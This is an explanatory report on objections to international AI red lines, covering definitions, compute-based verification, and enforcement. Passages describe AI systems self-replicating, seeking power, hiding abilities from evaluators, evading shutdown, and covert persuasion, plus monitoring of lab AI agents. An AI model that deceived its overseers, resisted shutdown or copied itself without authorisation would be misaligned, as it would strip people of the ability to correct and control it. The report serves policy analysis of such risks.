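# Objections to international AI red lines: vagueness, verification and enforceability

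## What are international AI red lines, and what are the objections to them?

International AI red lines are bans that governments would adopt together on particular uses or behaviours of AI they judge too dangerous to allow under any conditions. The idea borrows from arms control, where states have outlawed whole classes of weapon. AI scientists from China and the West proposed a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, and in September 2025 a much larger group took the demand to the United Nations as the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Red lines are still mostly a proposal, and in late November 2026 the head of the UN was still pressing states to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

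### Uses and behaviours

The campaign defines red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit in any circumstances. Uses are what people do with an AI system, and behaviours are what the system does or is able to do.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, uses impersonation to illustrate the difference between red lines on use and red lines on behaviour. A red line on use would forbid people from having a system imitate someone else's voice or face, even though the system is technically able to. A red line on behaviour would require that the system never claim to be human, no matter who tells it to, and that it resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The ban on use applies to the fraudster, while the ban on behaviour applies to whoever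 builds or releases the system, because no treaty can bind software.

The phrase "does, or is able to do" is ambiguous between behaviour and capability. A model that could explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, but refuses, has the capability without the behaviour. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate is largely about capabilities, with the burden on developers to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a specified dangerous capability. This is a much stricter requirement than requiring the model to refuse.

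### Bans and company thresholds

People also use "red line" for something weaker. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and defined a red line for them as a limit that "should trigger a big response" when crossed. A red line in this sense is a tripwire, which sets when to react but leaves open whether what lies beyond it stays forbidden.

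AI companies already run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and set thresholds, which are measurable values at which a rule begins to apply. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks that, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under this wording, a company that reaches a threshold adds safeguards and carries on once it considers them adequate, which a ban would not allow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a ban to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, under which states prohibit certain risks outright instead of managing them.

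The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a good example of the company approach. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches "High" capability before releasing it, and a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs safeguards while it is still in development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that OpenAI was revising the framework. The revision may not loosen the rules, but OpenAI was drafting rules that it would have to follow itself.

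Anthropic has a similar history. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a reworked version of the policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026).

The organisers of the Global Call start from this weakness. Their launch post, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, points out that companies are free to set their thresholds too high, or to set none, and that the more careful companies then lose ground. The organisers propose a common set of rules, but they do not fully separate bans from thresholds. The Call asks for red lines that "build upon and enforce" the voluntary commitments, and harmonised company thresholds would partly satisfy that request.

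### From Beijing to the United Nations

The Beijing list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024, and 24 people signed the resulting statement, according to *AI Safety in China #13*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, also signed.

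IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
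- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The ban on deception protects the rest, since a system that hides its abilities can defeat the tests for them.

The signatories also outlined how the red lines could be enforced. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain levels of capability or compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found its regulations up to standard. Developers would carry the burden of proof, which they could meet with tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials. The organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says the officials expressed enthusiasm, though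 this does not commit any government to act.

Eighteen months later, on 22 September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) launched the Global Call with The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The UN General Assembly was opening its high-level week, and the call had more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. By July 2026 they counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. Bengio, Hinton and Yao signed again. Other signatories include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international body that polices the chemical weapons ban. Some signatories work at companies that red lines would bind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.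 The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

They urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines already in operation and backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign's roadmap set a more modest goal for the same date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers of willing states to launch talks on a binding treaty. Either would start negotiations rather than put a ban into effect, so whether the deadline is met depends on which goal is used. Governments have meanwhile taken up related ideas. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. A state could accept mandatory testing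 as a way of managing risk without accepting any ban.

### What the Call would forbid

The organisers offer ten examples, six of uses and four of behaviours.

| Kind | Subject | What the example would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear weapons | Giving AI systems launch authority or critical command decisions |
| Use | Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
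| Use | Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Use | Impersonation | Systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human |
| Use | Children | Generating sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
| Use | Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts |
| Behaviour | Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
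| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help to develop such weapons |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination | Systems that nobody can shut down at once if humans lose control of them |

The campaign's organisers present these wordings as the kind of boundary that could win broad agreement. The campaign does not endorse any of them, and the organisers leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

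The subjects of the proposed red lines are more settled than their wording. The organisers held six workshops in five countries after the launch, and report that the same six domains came up each time: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* notes that mass surveillance is missing from the six, although it is in the list of examples. Participants at the Seventh Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, arrived at seven domains, which partly overlap with the six and include human rights and autonomous control of critical infrastructure.

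The organisers are firmer about the form a treaty should take. They want it to have three parts: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee the treaty.

Some early readers thought the call for red lines lacked substance. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* objected that its three pillars were the only concrete part, and that it left the hard part to governments with competing motives. A harsher version of the objection is that almost any AI regulation can be phrased as "prohibiting AI systems that...", so an appeal for red lines that doesn't specify any is hard to distinguish from an appeal for regulation in general.

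The organisers have publicly answered that scientists and diplomats have to work out precise definitions in talks, and that the examples show what such talks could produce. In the discussion under the launch post, they gave a political reason for a similar choice. They wrote that they wanted the broadest possible coalition, and that a text centred on human extinction would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. That seems a reasonable trade for a first appeal, but it means one can infer little from a signature on the Call about which actual ban the signatory would accept.

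### Defining, verifying and enforcing

Defining a rule means stating it clearly enough that two honest people with the same facts would agree on whether it had been broken. Verifying compliance means getting those facts, perhaps from a party with reason to hide them. Enforcing the rule means deterring a violation, stopping it, or responding to it afterwards.

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. The ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI is fairly easy to state but very hard to check, because nuclear powers do not open their command systems to rivals. The Biological Weapons Convention has outlawed a class of weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. For mass surveillance, the problem is enforcement. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that calls for a ban on it. Street cameras are fairly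 easy to see, but the recommendation carries no penalty.

Compute appeals to rule-makers because it can be measured as a count of operations, so a training run is either above the threshold or below it. Large runs also need a great many specialised chips, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. But compute is only a rough indicator of danger, and a dangerous model might fall below the limit. Evaluations measure danger more directly, but they lead to disputes over what a test result shows and who runs the test.

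Developers face the difficulty of verifying compliance before any foreign inspector does. *AI governance through global red lines* argues that, for many of today's large language models, developers probably cannot prove that the system will stay within a given red line, even a perfectly defined one. It concludes that they should then change how they build the systems, because the required level of safety depends on what people need and not on what developers can currently show.

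To enforce the red lines, the organisers of the Call propose a treaty that would align the rules across countries. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would check that companies and countries comply.

### The four objections

Field and colleagues heard many of the standard doubts in August and September 2025, when they asked researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profits about red lines for AI that automates AI research. The researchers split over whether such lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical obstacles. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed limits. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common each doubt is,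 and a better one to the reasoning behind it. The critics' case, from these interviews and elsewhere, comes to four claims:

1. The forbidden acts are too hard to define. A broad phrase invites endless argument about what counts, while a precise one, such as a score on a particular test, drifts away from the danger that prompted the ban.
2. Nobody can reliably check compliance. The evidence sits inside companies and states that guard their secrets, and access good enough to prove compliance could also show a rival what to copy or attack.
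3. Rival powers will not agree, or will not obey. A government that expects AI to decide its economic and military standing has reason to refuse a ban, or to sign and cheat, and no higher authority can compel it.
4. Bans would burden useful innovation. Many of the capabilities at issue are dual-use, meaning that they serve harmless and harmful purposes alike, so a line drawn too early or too widely would stop work that benefits people.

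## Can a red line be defined precisely without banning useful work?

A red line that is worded too broadly bans harmless work, including work that defends against the danger at issue. If it is worded too narrowly, a company can comply while continuing whatever prompted the ban. For example, a treaty that forbade AI systems to give information useful for making a dangerous pathogen would rule out a good biology tutor and a lot of vaccine research. If the treaty instead forbade them to print any of forty listed genetic sequences, a model could legally help someone design a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list.

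Some advocates of red lines admit that their own drafts have this problem. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a Forum advisory council, writing for themselves, set three criteria: a line should be clear and measurable, crossing it should be obviously and severely wrong, and it should apply in the same way everywhere. They list nine candidates and concede that some fall short. Whether advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation law has grey areas and varies between countries, and countries disagree about which groups discrimination law should protect. The concession about weapons is the most damaging, because governments agree on the goal there more than on almost any other, yet they would still have to decide how much help from an AI system is too much.

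### Banning an outcome, a capability or an input

A treaty can forbid a result, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, or a capability, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself onto other computers. It can also limit an input to building the system that inspectors can measure, such as compute.

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez objects to defining a red line by the outcome it is meant to prevent. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025) criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) that define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that such a rule takes effect only after the harm, and extinction leaves nobody to enforce it. Courts can tolerate vague definitions in ordinary law, she argues, because wrongly deciding between murder and manslaughter is tragic but does not end civilisation.

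A ban on any AI system that could cause extinction can apply in advance if someone is responsible for estimating the probability. One supporter of the Global Call has suggested a panel of experts for this. But the panel would then decide what is banned, and developers could not tell whether a system was legal until it had ruled.

Hernandez would rather ban the dangerous precursor and attach strict liability to it, so that the developer is liable regardless of intent or whether harm follows. European data protection law already lets regulators fine a company for poor security without any intentional breach, and American export law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. For AI, she suggests banning capabilities such as autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, though she offers these only as illustrations.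 If specialists do not supply definitions like these, she expects officials to use compute limits and company lawyers to find ways around them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which reports a closed-door session of 76 experts at the Athens Roundtable in December 2025, warns that a compute limit has to change if developers learn to reach the same capability with much less compute.

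Her main precedent, nuclear arms control, is weaker than it looks. She says it succeeded by banning specific things: tests of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles able to carry 500 kg over 300 km. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls the plutonium and uranium figures "significant quantities", roughly the amounts from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The agency uses them to decide how much missing material its inspectors must be able to detect. They are not legal limits on possession. Japan lawfully holds tonnes of plutonium under inspection, while a non-nuclear state that built a bomb with less than 8 kg would still break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement among supplier states, not a treaty. The test-ban treaty forbids any nuclear explosion without giving a number,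 and it has never entered into force.

Her point about timing still holds. Nuclear inspectors respond to missing material long before anyone detonates a weapon, and an AI rule would need some equivalent. But the nuclear record doesn't support writing the number into the ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses quite general terms to forbid non-nuclear states from making nuclear weapons. The technical figures are in the inspectorate's working rules, which experts can change without reopening the treaty. That arrangement makes even more sense for AI, because a given amount of compute can train a better model every year, while a kilogram of plutonium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1970.

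### Self-improvement

One of the Global Call's examples would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording can now be tested against Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work. The estimate appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that also covers how Anthropic oversees its AI agents and divides its compute. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

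The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic used a scale running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI leads the work, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in over 90%. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude rate its own contribution to them.

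Whether this crosses the line depends first on what "significantly" means. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, studied the same question inside the company from August to October. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. AI alone would then have made progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement, although the two measures are not quite the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets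 a much higher threshold. One of its tests for "Critical" self-improvement is making a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

"Authorization" is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. If that counts as authorization, a laboratory could legally hand every experiment to AI as long as an executive approved the programme. If a person has to approve each step, no laboratory working this way could comply. Anthropic counted more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, IT之家 reports. An automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them. A separate system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

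| Word | Possible meaning | Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly | AI measurably speeds up research | Yes |
| Significantly | AI doubles the pace | Probably just short |
| Significantly | AI multiplies the pace by five | Well short |
| Authorization | People approve the programme and the release | Given |
| Authorization | People approve each action | Not given |

A violation requires an improvement that counts as significant and lacks authorisation, so the same facts can support either verdict. The words "capable of" complicate this further because the test becomes what a system could do unsupervised, so a good record of supervision is no defence. On that reading, the line probably has not been crossed. According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training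 a model. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence is too thin to measure or forecast the extent of this automation.

The 2024 IDAIS Beijing statement is tighter. It omits "significantly" and requires human "approval and assistance". It also counts the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers Claude's work on the next Claude, whereas the Call leaves open whether that counts as Claude improving "itself". The Beijing wording would ban fully automated AI research even if the chief executive approved it, because no human would be assisting. Anthropic's 26% would probably be allowed if supervising counts as assisting.

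Some participants in Athens preferred a ban that an engineer could check. They wanted to outlaw "online learning", in which a model keeps updating itself from new data while in use. This rule is clear, but it seems to cover the wrong systems. Claude's research feeds into the next model through ordinary training, so the ban would not affect it, but as worded the ban would cover spam filters and fraud detectors that learn continuously. The Future Society also records the objection that AI-driven self-improvement is a continuous process that has already begun, which makes any limit look arbitrary. Other participants expected companies and governments to pass off superficial human oversight as sufficient, especially when they could cite national security.

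### Persuasion

The Call's persuasion example would forbid using systems more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations. The Athens version would bar the release of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities based on behavioural targeting or psychological profiling. One half of the definition, how a system compares with human experts, no longer has to be guessed.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about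 eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for it.

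In text conversations, current systems already fit the description "more persuasive than human experts". The models were ordinary commercial ones, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and a ban based on the capability alone would take them off the market. The Athens wording might allow all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to supply information, and its lead seems to have come from the volume of information, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to replies of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, it used 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. A regulator could easily measure compliance with such a cap, but the cap would ruin chatbots for nearly everything people use them for.

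The other half of the wording, manipulating large populations, depends on what people do with the system. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to manipulation. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions: a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

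Covert influence, which sounds more like a violation, was therefore much weaker than open influence. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence of such effects outside studies. Even the effect of open AI persuasion fades, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after a median of ten months. These findings show that a persuasion score measured in a laboratory is a poor stand-in for the harm. Covert persuasion could still be harmful, since one point might matter to a campaign that could reach hundreds of millions of people.

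A ban on persuasive AI would also remove its good uses. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, so an accuracy requirement can distinguish propaganda from debunking, which a limit on persuasiveness cannot do.

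The experts in Athens similarly could not agree on what counts as "material" manipulation, or on how to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm, since effects vary from person to person and often come late. Several argued that the industry's demand for quantifiable evidence could mean that nobody ever addresses slow, widespread harms. One suggestion was to compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI alone in controlled studies. Such studies can measure how persuasive a system is, as the debating experiments did, but someone still has to decide how much persuasiveness to allow.

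### What a ban might cost

The argument that red lines would hurt innovation is strongest when the same capability can be both dangerous and protective. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. A treaty that stopped AI from improving AI would also stop this work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but that does not make it wrong. The company also says that these benefits do not by themselves justify rapid self-improvement.

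Red lines would also burden users. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, a 2025 Computerworld article, discussed the burden on businesses. A firm that builds products on someone else's model might have to show that each product stays within red lines that the firm did not set and cannot test. Participants in Athens warned that broad bans meant to protect children could restrict children's freedom of expression or keep them from learning to live with AI, and that providers might withdraw from regions with strict rules. They also noted that adopting AI slowly in power grids and other infrastructure harms countries economically and socially, which gives governments a reason to avoid strict limits.

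Most of this is prediction. No international red line on AI is in force, so nobody has been able to measure the drawbacks of one, and the warnings about compliance, withdrawal and slow adoption come without figures. The experiments on debunking and charitable giving do show benefits that would be lost under a ban on highly persuasive systems, but they are not evidence that a ban on covert political manipulation would have significant drawbacks.

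Supporters answer that governments often ban products without wrecking their industries. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, cite powdered medical gloves and lawn darts, which the American consumer safety regulator banned in 1988 after a few deaths. These examples show that a regulator need not wait for mass casualties. They are weaker evidence that a ban can spare useful work, because a lawn dart has only one use and banning it takes nothing else away. The equivalent for a general-purpose model is a short list of narrow bans, mostly on uses. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the Call, went partway towards this position when he accepted, in reply to a critic, that some proposed red lines are useless or even harmful.

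Exemptions for authorised research would also help, but more for some red lines than others. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes, and its prohibitions apply when someone sells or uses a system, not while a company develops one. Hernandez considers that a serious gap, since a company can still build a prohibited system in-house. The gap looks tolerable, even useful, for persuasion, because scientists need persuasive systems to study persuasion and the harm comes from releasing or misusing them. It could defeat the purpose of a red line on self-improvement, because the feared event would happen in a laboratory, during research the company had authorised.

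Another objection is that thresholds are arbitrary. *AI red lines: a research agenda*, from the campaign's side, expects no sharp transition between today's models and superintelligence, and concludes that governments must draw their lines before the point of no return, wherever that is. Defenders of the Call add that aviation and nuclear regulators also work with a tolerable chance of disaster that they could have set ten times higher or lower. This seems right, because an arbitrary threshold can work if everyone knows it and a competent body keeps it up to date.

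The body would need good evidence, though, and companies currently decide how much of that outsiders may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR's staff had seen that evidence, but a foreign government trying to judge whether Anthropic's models were "significantly" improving themselves would have only the published version.

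## Could one country check that another is complying?

METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic with the company's consent, but a government checking on a rival cannot count on that. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore start with the hardware. The thousands of chips in a large training run need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can look for. One H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, draws about as much power as an average home, according to Scher's 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town.

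Few companies can make these chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. The other inputs to AI are much harder to track. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up hardly any space.

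### From declaration to inspection

Under the simplest scheme in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), each government registers the locations of its AI chips. Inspectors visit the sites, check a random sample of chips against the register, and install cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed. New chips are added to the register as they leave the factory. Operators keep tamper-evident records of what the chips are doing, and inspectors compare these with outside evidence, such as satellite images, power use, sales documents and reports from employees. If the evidence doesn't match, inspectors can demand to inspect a suspect site at short notice.

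Inspection on this scale has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

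The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch located only 15% of the 20.2 million in particular facilities, but it relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first check to fail as violations require less compute. Monitoring of declared sites and new chips should keep working for longer.

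### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a treaty requires permission for any training run above 10^26 operations. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the training run uses 40% of that capacity. With 10,000 chips, the time needed is:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

With 100,000 chips, the training run takes about 29 days. If better methods cut the compute needed for an equally capable model ninefold, the smaller cluster can train that model in about 32 days, almost as fast as the larger one could before. The run also uses only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so it no longer needs permission.

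A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models every year. Regulators can lower it, but then they have to watch smaller clusters, which are harder to find. In the example, a developer willing to wait the original 289 days would need only about 1,100 chips. If regulators kept lowering the threshold, they would eventually have to inspect ordinary computer rooms. Baker and colleagues accept this and doubt that any regime could indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They want verification to cover the newest models, so that governments understand them and can prepare defences before others catch up.

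### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, whose report is a RAND working paper, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that the declared computing work is what really ran, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on the side, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A violator needs only one weak point, so the regime is about as good as its worst-performed task. The report proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

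1. Security features inside AI chips could sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model. They give the most direct view of what the chips did.
2. Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs. Inspectors would also re-run samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, then check whether the total adds up.
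4. Whistleblower programmes could give employees a protected, confidential way to report violations.
5. Interviews with staff could expose contradictions in a false account.
6. National intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other side's cooperation.

The first three are largely unbuilt or untested against a determined state. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of major companies' chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Engineers can add taps and sensors to existing chips, which avoids some of these problems, but a precise system might need millions of devices, and sensors leave a margin of error that could hide a smaller violation. Baker and colleagues expect all three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until there is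 substantial progress, and found that most of the research problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has since described a way to record traffic into and out of a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. It does not address undeclared clusters.

The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. They depend on how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini. Nobody knows how well these layers would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team. As laboratories hand more research to AI, which Anthropic is already doing, fewer employees will know enough to report a violation.

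Verification can be useful even if it is imperfect. Scher and Thiergart aim to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. The 29-day run in the example would then take about eight years, and the result would probably be obsolete by then. One of their more practical ideas is to limit connections between chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still answer users' text questions, but they would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The method might stop working if developers get better at training models across distant sites.

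Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of development, and that physical access can often replace the missing technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic, finding that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Chinese and Western researchers have since started working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) sets out three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspectors and whistleblowers seem to belong to the first, cryptographic certificates to the second, and monitored chips and data centres to the third. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and still need testing, and mutually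 trusted research is a task in its own right.

### What compute records leave out

Compute records can show how much calculation took place, and where and when, but not how the resulting model behaves or what people do with it. NIPP, an American defence think tank, objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. Compute records also miss some gains in capability because, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, models can gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer, without a new training run.

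The objection is right about most of the proposed red lines. Compute records bear directly on only the first one below.

| Red line | What outsiders could observe | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement without authorisation | Size and timing of training runs; records of human approval | Whether the people approving understood the work |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Results of confidential tests on a declared model | Whether the model hid its abilities; what other versions can do |
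| AI control of nuclear launch | Official doctrine and declared procedures | What the command software does |
| Weapons without human control | The weapons, exercises and some strike records | Whether operators exercise judgement |
| Systems that nobody can shut down | A shutdown drill with inspectors present | Whether copies are running elsewhere |

Older treaties could often rely on physical differences between weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from the warheads. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this case with military AI, where no physical measurement of a drone can confirm what its model will do, and the owner can change the model after the inspectors leave.

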